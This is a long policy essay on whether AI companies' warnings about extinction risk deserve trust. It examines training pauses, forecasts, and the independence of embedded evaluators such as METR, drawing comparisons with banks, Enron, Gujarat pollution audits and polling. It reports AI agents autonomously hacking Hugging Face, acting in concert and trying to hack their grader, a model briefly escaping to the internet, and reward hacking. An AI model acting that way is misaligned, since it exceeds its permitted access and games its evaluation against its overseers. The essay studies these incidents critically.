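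Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't solve the problem, and can make it worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had participants guess the value of coins in jars seen briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had looked at the jars more closely suggested a figure.

| How the adviser earned money | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
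| From accurate guesses | About $16 | About $14 |
| From high guesses, without the guesser knowing | About $20 | About $17 |
| From high guesses, with the guesser knowing | About $24 | About $18 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, but their advisers exaggerated more, and the guessers did worse than those who weren't told. The researchers thought advisers exaggerated partly because they expected guessers to discount the advice, and partly because they felt they had given fair warning. Guessing the value of coins in a jar is very different from judging AI policy, but a listener who hears an executive admit to a financial stake still shouldn't assume the admission solves the problem.

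Removing the conflict works better. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, having to disclose it led many to avoid it. Dan Hendrycks did something similar when he said he would give up his shares in Gray Swan.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI twice paused some of its training in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to earn a reward) on its newest models for two weeks. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and product work continued.

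OpenAI paused training for the second time in September, after an internal research model briefly got limited access to the internet. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted in The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, about a week after the company announced the pause, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

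OpenAI said that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI was losing more than that every three hours, based on the quarterly loss of $12.3 billion reported by Liu Xiaojie (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The delay to training probably cost far more, especially since OpenAI's revenue was well behind Anthropic's. But Altman expected the pause to affect later releases rather than the next models.

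A company that didn't believe in existential risk might also have paused. OpenAI's models had just broken into another company's systems, and any business would want to fix the fault before it led to lawsuits. OpenAI had already said in its policy on dangerous models that it would halt development at the level of danger it now suspected. Bernie Sanders was threatening legislation, and TechSpot wondered how much that influenced the decision to pause. Liu quoted people online who suspected marketing, or an excuse for disappointing training runs, and noted that outsiders could hardly tell whether they were right.

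The pauses also gave OpenAI useful publicity. ABC News reported that when the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain from their warnings, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that the company had recently paused training. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI thought its security was inadequate, but weak evidence about whether its leaders fear extinction.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July. It disclosed the pause only around the beginning of September. In mid-August it had said that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company that paused for publicity would presumably have announced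 it at the time, but outsiders can't check a pause they don't know about. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that companies needed to slow down in predictable and verifiable ways.

### What Anthropic says it gave up

Anthropic's chief executive says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The essay gives a figure for two of these sacrifices.

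The first was in China. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This was a noticeable loss, since Anthropic's revenue was running at about $5 billion a year when it announced the policy in September 2025. But a company that cared only about beating its Chinese competitors or pleasing Washington might have done the same.

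The second was a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Deseret News (2026) reported that the Pentagon ended it in February 2026 after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The contract was small for a company then valued at $380 billion, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also said he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Fortune (2026), that label could have stopped every company that did business with the Pentagon from using Claude.

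Anthropic refused anyway, before it knew how far the department would go. The department applied the label, but Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. Claude reached the top of the US app store charts after the dispute, and Mills noted that it wasn't clear whether Anthropic had lost money overall. It is fairer to judge the decision by the risk Anthropic could see when it refused, which was considerable, than by the outcome.

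The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will keep some promises when the government threatens it. It is only indirect evidence about existential risk, because a company could object to mass surveillance without thinking AI might kill everyone. Withholding Mythos Preview from general sale was more closely related to Anthropic's warnings, but it also had commercial advantages.

### The listing that Amodei did not delay

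Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, wrote in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very concerned about the danger but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

Going ahead with the listing should hardly change anyone's opinion of Amodei's sincerity, even though it sounds damning. He thinks that Anthropic has more influence on the rest of the industry when it is ahead, and staying ahead takes a lot of money. Suppose a sincere founder with that view would go ahead with the listing 90% of the time, and an insincere one 99% of the time. A listener who thought there was a 50% chance that Amodei was sincere should then lower that estimate to about 48%. If he had delayed the listing, the same figures would have raised it to about 91%. Delaying would have been strong evidence of sincerity, but so few founders of either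 kind would delay that going ahead is only weak evidence against it.

Karpf's broader argument doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A slowdown that bound everyone would let Anthropic keep its lead, which it could lose by slowing down alone. Karpf would prefer strict government penalties, such as making AI companies liable when their products hack websites, and the merits of that proposal have little to do with how worried Amodei is.

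### Forecasts and what happened

A good track record is a reason to trust someone whatever their motives, because selfish people can make accurate predictions too. The record only helps if the predictions had dates and were specific enough to be proven wrong. Amodei has made several such predictions, and so have other people on both sides.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
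| LeCun: a model trained only on text will never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | January 2022 | Never | Wrong within about a year |
| Amodei: AI could enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks | July 2023 | July 2025 to July 2026 | Unclear |
| Musk: AI will probably be smarter than any human | April 2024 | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Amodei: AI will write 90% of code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Wrong in general, roughly right at Anthropic |
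| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | Wrong in general, close at Anthropic |
| Amodei: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | May 2025 | May 2026 to May 2030 | Still open |
| Amodei: a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet | September 2026 | March to September 2027 | Not yet due |

In October 2025 Amodei defended his first forecast about code, saying it had come true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune in January 2026 that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code. But Amodei hadn't limited the forecast to such companies when he made it in March 2025, and even Google was reporting that AI wrote only about half of its code. He seems to have been right about the direction and too early about the date, perhaps because he saw how fast Anthropic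 was changing and expected everyone else to keep up. Such a mistake doesn't require dishonesty, only the one-sided background that Eagly and her colleagues described.

The forecast about jobs has years left to run, and US unemployment was well below 10% when the period began. There was some early evidence for the part about young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Other economists blamed the fall on higher interest rates or too much hiring during the pandemic. A relative fall of 13% is also much smaller than the loss of half the jobs. Amodei said only that this "could" happen, which would partly excuse him if it didn't.

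The warnings about autonomous cyberattacks did better. In 2016, before Anthropic existed, Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described "reward hacking" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A system trained to earn a reward may find a way to get it that its designers didn't intend. For example, a cleaning robot might switch off its cameras so that it can't see any mess. The paper didn't say when this would become dangerous. In April 2025 Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, told Axios that AI "employees" would probably start working on company networks within a year, and that one might hack its employer's systems while completing a task.

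Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased one, had identified Hugging Face as a possible source of models and data for completing their test. Amodei wrote that the agents worked as a group, sacrificed themselves for its success, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Nolan reported that the nonprofit Redwood Research, which helped investigate, concluded that the agents were trying to get a high score and had no long-term plan.

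Anthropic and Meta also reported hacks by their own agents, though ABC News noted that the models in those cases already had internet access. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during tests of cybersecurity skills, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

Warnings that AI would attack computers on its own initiative, in pursuit of a goal someone had given it, were right. Clinton's prediction was about three months early, and he had imagined the attack coming from a company's AI employee, but it came from a model in a test. The incident is weaker evidence that AI will cause extinction, which would require far more capable systems that people could not stop. It should still raise a listener's estimate of that risk, because agents are more likely to ignore limits in pursuit of a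 score if AI is hard to control than if it is easy to control.

A track record can't show whether someone's estimate of the probability of extinction is right. If Evan Hubinger says there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade and it doesn't happen, his estimate may still have been reasonable, since he gave survival a 90% chance. Forecasters can show that their 10% estimates are good if they make many of them and the predicted events happen about one time in ten. Nobody can do that with extinction, so the best available substitute is a good record of predictions about code or cyberattacks. It is not a very good substitute, because someone can understand how fast AI is improving and still be wrong about whether people can control it.

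### When nothing happens

A warning that leads people to prevent a problem can later look like a false alarm. In the 1990s, programmers warned that many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, little went wrong, and many people decided that the experts had exaggerated.

Bayes' rule shows why that conclusion was too quick. Suppose a danger has a 50% chance of being real, and a real danger has an 80% chance of leading to disaster if nobody acts. If nobody acts and no disaster follows, the probability that the danger was real falls to about 17%. Now suppose people take precautions that cut the chance of disaster from 80% to 8%. If no disaster follows, the probability falls only to about 48%, because disaster was unlikely whether or not the danger was real.

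A person who raises a false alarm can abuse this argument by claiming that the precautions worked, so other evidence is important. Programmers working on the year 2000 problem found and corrected many real faults, which shows that they hadn't invented the problem. But countries that spent much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, so other countries had probably spent more than they needed to.

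Amodei's warning about biological weapons is hard to judge for the same reason. In May 2025, just before the period he had named, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. No large biological attack followed. The safeguards may have stopped one, or nobody may have planned one, or the model may not have been much help.

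The best evidence in cases like this comes from near misses and faults that people find in time. In October, after OpenAI had tightened its security and resumed training, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to KSL. If OpenAI fixes them and its models stay where they are supposed to, nobody will be able to prove that the repairs prevented an attack, but the vulnerabilities will still be evidence of a risk.

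## Whether the proposed outside evaluators would be independent

METR and Redwood Research could look for vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems only because OpenAI gave them access. Amodei wants every frontier company to give outsiders continuing access of this kind, and Anthropic has started doing so. Critics say evaluators can't be much of a check on the company that invited them.

### What Amodei proposed

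The other two steps of the September plan, agreements among companies in democracies and agreements with authoritarian governments, depend on the embedded evaluators. A company could secretly break either kind of agreement, so Amodei calls the evaluators the key step in verifying that companies keep their promises. The evaluators would check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help judge whether its models are aligned, including during training.

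Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests that late could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models and has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But it is right about the timing, since one of the models in the attack was unreleased.

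At the end of November, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee that the speed limit would keep humans involved in AI development and that Anthropic had begun taking voluntary steps towards the principles (*METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The embedded evaluators at Anthropic are one of these steps, and no law yet requires them.

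### What METR may do at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from the nonprofit METR. The six-person team received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

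Anthropic chose these evaluators itself. It says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its largest assessment of Anthropic but accepted free tokens, the units companies charge for when people use their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

In the role that Amodei described in September, the evaluators report what they find but can't stop a training run or a release. Someone else has to act on their findings. They also depend on Anthropic's continued cooperation, which it doesn't give to everyone. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

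METR's main power is to publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can redact confidential information. METR may then disclose that Anthropic redacted information and whether the findings depended on it.

Anthropic had less control over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) than over some of METR's earlier work. When METR (2026) summarised its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could edit the text. It could also have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed to write before the October announcement.

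| Published in 2026 | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September, on the research abilities of Mythos 5.1 | Mainly scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview; also ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
| 20 October, on misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it; redacted nothing |
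| 5 November, on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Internal data and about fifteen interviews, over eleven weeks | Could redact confidential information; redacted most of the key evidence |

Anthropic redacted nothing when it could have vetoed the whole review. It redacted a great deal later, when it had less control, probably because METR had learned many more secrets by then. Deeper access lets evaluators reach better-informed conclusions, but it can also make those conclusions harder for others to check.

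### The assessment that Parliament could not read

METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. One benchmark index gave 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

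Given this uncertainty, readers would want to see the evidence, but Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could speed up other AI developers. That is a good safety reason for secrecy if AI is advancing dangerously fast, but a company trying to protect its lead would give the same reason.

METR used its access to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave an estimate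 just below 2, with a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

This is the best evidence so far that access to private information helps, because nobody outside Anthropic could have noticed the difference without it. But it is not a hard test of METR's independence. Amodei had been saying since September that AI was speeding up its own development, so a finding of rapid progress supported his argument, and it probably didn't put off investors. A finding that Anthropic had broken a safety promise would be a harder test.

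On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White refused on 4 December. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. This would meet most of Anthropic's stated objection, because a confidential copy would help rival developers only if someone leaked it.

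### The case against METR

The most detailed attack on METR came earlier, four days after Amodei's September essay. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers its title question with "No" in the subtitle.

Gyges's main objection is that METR's staff are too close to the people they would be checking. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks the same standard would often require METR to do so.

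The second objection is about staff size. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Gyges doubts that more than a few people at METR work directly on evaluating models. The November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people.

Gyges also doubts that METR is financially independent. The free tokens are worth millions of dollars, though Gyges doesn't suggest that METR would sell them. METR split off from an organisation funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving also funded a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that program later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR all along, but admits having no proof. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The money should help with its staff shortage,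 but whether it makes METR more independent depends on who the funders are.

Neither METR nor Anthropic seems to have answered Gyges point by point. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight". METR and Gyges agreed, at least at that time, on how little METR could do. Amodei, not METR, compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Gyges considers METR complicit because it didn't correct him.

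Nine days later, Ajeya Cotra published the closest thing to a reply, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators too. This would make it harder for companies to get away with choosing overly friendly evaluators. She also thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety, because companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove.

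Cotra's answer is good, but it only works if companies let evaluators publish the evidence, and the November assessment fell well short of her standard. Gyges is right that METR doesn't meet an accountant's standard of independence. But calling it "not a meaningful check" now seems too strong, since METR has publicly disputed part of Anthropic's risk report, and Anthropic couldn't stop it.

### Banks and Enron

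Karpf objects that Amodei's comparison with banks leaves out the government's role. Supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it, and the threat of heavy fines makes banks listen to them. Karpf doesn't think this kind of monitoring works without government enforcement.

US federal law lets examiners inspect a bank's books and question its staff. The bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, and their agency can remove its executives or order it to stop a dangerous practice. Banks pay for much of this supervision through compulsory fees. An evaluator can therefore be fairly independent even if the industry funds it, as long as a company that dislikes its findings can't withhold the money.

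Legal powers help only if supervisors use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had seen many of the problems but hadn't acted forcefully enough to make the bank fix them.

Karpf also thinks that embedded evaluators will want to work for the companies. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that someone who sits in the same office and analyses the same data for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If evaluators' pay did match the companies', he thinks the money would have to come from people already invested in Anthropic.

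Making outside evaluation compulsory wouldn't stop evaluators from leaving for better-paid jobs at the AI companies they assess. Bank examinations are compulsory, yet examiners earn less than bankers and often go to work for them. US law makes some senior examiners wait a year before joining a bank they supervised. A similar rule for AI evaluators would be simple to write, though it might discourage talented people from taking the job.

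Public officials have conflicts of interest too. The chair of ARIA, a British public body that funds research, much of it on AI, took a global lobbying job at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep both roles. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee chair Chi Onwurah told the government this was "a clear conflict of interest".

Karpf thinks that embedded evaluators would resemble Arthur Andersen more than bank supervisors. Andersen was the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. The comparison slightly weakens his argument about legal force, because the law already required Enron to have an outside auditor. A better explanation for the failed audits is that Andersen depended on Enron's business. Enron paid the firm $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and many of Enron's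 accountants had come from Andersen.

METR resembles Andersen in that the company it examines chose it and people move easily between the two, but METR takes no fees. Accenture is a closer match to Andersen, because it and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell businesses AI services based on Claude. Reporting something damaging about Anthropic could hurt Accenture's own sales.

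### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence about what makes auditors honest comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required many plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The regulator could close plants that broke the limits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly chose about half of 473 plants to receive a new kind of audit for two years. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had engineers check some of their readings by repeating them. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

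Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a standard. Plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest improvement that came mostly from the worst polluters.

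In Gujarat, auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new rules. The incentives made a large difference, and they would probably matter for AI evaluators too. This is a reason not to rely much on METR's good character, which even Gyges praises.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | US bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The plant | Chance | A government agency | Anthropic |
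| Who pays them | The plant | A central pool | The agency, largely from compulsory fees | METR, though Anthropic gives it free tokens |
| Who can check their work | The regulator, but it rarely did | Engineers who repeated some readings | Their agency and government auditors | Outsiders, but without most of the key evidence |
| Can the company get rid of them? | Yes, by hiring someone else | No | No | Yes |
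| What can follow a bad report | Fines or closure | Fines or closure | Orders, fines or closure | Mainly bad publicity |

METR has only one of the features that Duflo and her colleagues introduced, which is that the company it evaluates doesn't pay it. This protects METR less than it would an ordinary auditor. An auditor in Gujarat who told the truth might lose a customer. METR could still lose its access to Anthropic, which it needs for its work and which its donors presumably value.

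Some of the missing features would be hard to copy. Gujarat had plenty of auditors to assign at random, but very few organisations can evaluate frontier AI. Engineers could also measure a chimney's smoke again, whereas Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Two competent evaluators could honestly disagree about the same evidence.

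A government could still choose the evaluators from a small pool, charge the companies for them, and let a second team see the unredacted evidence. Byrne's committee would do a rough version of this last check if Anthropic gave it a confidential copy. The researchers in Gujarat changed several features at once, so their experiment can't show which features a law on AI could safely leave out.

The same features matter for judging Amodei's proposed law. In September he was already calling on governments to require other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators, although Gyges accuses him of wanting the industry to regulate itself. Such a law would meet Karpf's objection that nothing forces companies to let evaluators in. But if it let each company choose and replace its own evaluator, it would keep one of the main weaknesses of Gujarat's old system.

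### Asilomar

Researchers have drafted rules for their own dangerous work before. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and cause cancer. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

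About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the research could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The group also agreed to postpone a few kinds of experiment, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes.

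The organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. They invited some lawyers and journalists, but the public had no real part in the decision, and neither did the technicians who would be among the first to fall ill after an accident. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, objected at the time.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in 1976. A laboratory that broke them could lose its federal grants. The guidelines didn't bind private companies, though many said they would follow them. Congress considered several bills but passed none. Within a few years the NIH began relaxing the rules, as the research continued without causing any known harm.

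Many scientists remember Asilomar as a success, because research went ahead and no disaster followed. Others think the biologists overestimated the danger. As with the year 2000 problem, it is hard to tell how much the precautions achieved. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that Asilomar is a poor model for newer technologies, because the scientists defined the problem as one of laboratory safety and left out larger questions.

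Some evidence from the same period suggests that the public could have helped. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of local residents studied them. The residents heard from scientists on both sides and allowed the work to go ahead in early 1977, with a few precautions beyond those the NIH required.

Berg doubted that the Asilomar meeting would be easy to repeat. In 2008 he wrote in Nature that most of the scientists there had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, while many of their successors worked for companies with commercial interests to protect. Public funding also gave the government a way to enforce the rules without new legislation, because the biologists needed its grants. Anthropic and OpenAI get their money from investors and customers, so a government would probably have to pass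 a law to hold them to a similar agreement.

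## How trust in the warnings affects public opinion and law

Legislators are less likely to vote for a law binding Anthropic and OpenAI if they think the industry's warnings are a sales pitch, or if they think their voters believe that. In the autumn of 2026, most Americans took the danger of AI seriously but distrusted the people warning them about it.

### What Americans told pollsters

Politico surveyed over 2,000 adults in September 2026, when Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay were prominent in the news. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 26% thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. In the same survey, 63% saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity (*Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, Common Dreams, 2026). About 17% were almost certain that it could,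 while 22% saw a very small risk or none. The parties differed less than they do on most subjects, with 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's seeing at least a moderate chance.

Landymore concluded that the public largely believed what AI leaders said. People may believe the warnings of danger, but most have little or no trust in the leaders themselves. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 3% of adults trusted the leaders of AI companies a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much and 45% not at all. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.

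These answers must come largely from the same people. If 74% of adults have little or no trust in the leaders and only 14% do not support the standards, then at least 60% of adults both distrust the leaders and want the standards, which is at least four out of five of those who distrust them. By the same arithmetic, since 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, at least 47% had this concern and also distrusted the leaders.

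Most of the distrust also seems to be about something other than the warnings. If the people in the two polls were similar, at least 48% of Americans distrust AI company leaders without thinking that their warnings are a marketing stunt.

Poll results depend heavily on the question asked. The table includes an earlier poll by the magazine The Argument, which Jain (2026) described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, and an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which Fortune reported in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

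| Question | Poll | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will humanity go extinct because of AI? | The Argument, 3,008 registered voters, May to June | 27% said it was likely |
| What is the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | Politico, September | 63% said moderate or higher |
| Are you concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac, September | 73% said very or somewhat |
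| Is AI now so advanced that development should pause? | Politico, September | 48% agreed |
| Which of four paces should US companies follow? | Quinnipiac, September | 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety |
| How fast is AI developing? | AP-NORC, October | 64% said too fast |

The first three answers are compatible, because someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction could be very concerned about it and still not call it likely. The attack on Hugging Face also happened between the first poll and the other two, so part of the difference may be a real change of opinion.

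The gap between 48% and 30% is easier to explain, because Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate option and 47% took it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September, likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The public makes the same distinction between pacing and pausing that Amodei insists on.

Some of this concern predated the September warnings. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had already found that nearly three-quarters of adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. The institute campaigns for that policy, so its questions may be slanted, but pollsters without a campaign later found similar results.

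### Why people can distrust the speaker and support the rule

Someone who thinks AI executives are dishonest has more reason to want outsiders checking their work. When the Future of Life Institute asked adults who should determine how advanced AI develops, they preferred international scientific organisations, followed by national regulators, independent scientific organisations and then AI companies.

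Trust in a company's leaders also involves much more than whether a particular statement of theirs is true. When Philip Morris acknowledged on its website in 1999 that smoking causes lung cancer, few people can have concluded that the company was now trustworthy, or doubted the danger because they distrusted the company. They had heard about cancer from their doctors. Americans also have other sources of worry about AI, including news of AI agents breaking into computer systems, the threat to their own jobs, and science fiction. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press, mentioned *The Terminator*, but his main fear was of self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night.

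Many people who are optimistic about AI want it regulated, so belief in the warnings can't be the only reason people support regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July. Of those who expected AI's effects to be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little to regulate it, as did 43% of the small group who expected very positive effects.

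Still, 86% support for "independent safety standards" is probably about as high as support for regulation gets. Hardly anyone is against safety, and the question mentions no drawback except slower AI and doesn't specify which agency would set the standards. People agree less when they have to choose a regulator. In a Fox News poll from late 2025, only about one voter in ten wanted no regulation of AI, but older voters tended to prefer that Congress regulate it, while younger ones tended to think the industry should monitor itself, and 11% chose the president. CBS News found in another poll that most Americans doubt government policy will ensure AI is used appropriately. In the AP-NORC poll, few thought either party had an advantage on the issue, and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it.

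Support for a rule also puts little pressure on legislators unless people base their votes on it. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. Jain points out that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and still put two other issues first. In June, at least, a senator who ignored the danger had little risk of losing those voters over it. AI has become a bigger political subject since the events of the summer.

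### From Jack Clark's essay to a "HOAX"

In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay called *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared people thinking about AI to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark wrote, we turn on the light and find real creatures, and the people who insist they are only a pile of clothes are wrong.

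Clark said he was afraid partly because he was optimistic about what the technology would be able to do. He described a 2016 OpenAI experiment in which an AI system was supposed to win a boat-racing game but instead scored more points by going round in circles, crashing and catching fire. He worried that later systems would pursue the wrong goals in the same way and would increasingly help to design their successors. His mild policy advice was that companies should listen more to the public's worries and the public should demand more information from companies.

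David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

Two parts of the accusation are easy to check. Legislators in every state introduced AI bills in 2025, many of them on subjects like deepfakes that had little to do with Anthropic, so the company can hardly have been the main cause. The state law Anthropic had supported most prominently, California's SB 53, reserved its main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Amodei made this point in a public reply a week later. Clark also didn't ask for a licence or any other barrier to competitors in his essay. These facts make start-ups an unlikely target, though they don't show that Anthropic's motives were pure.

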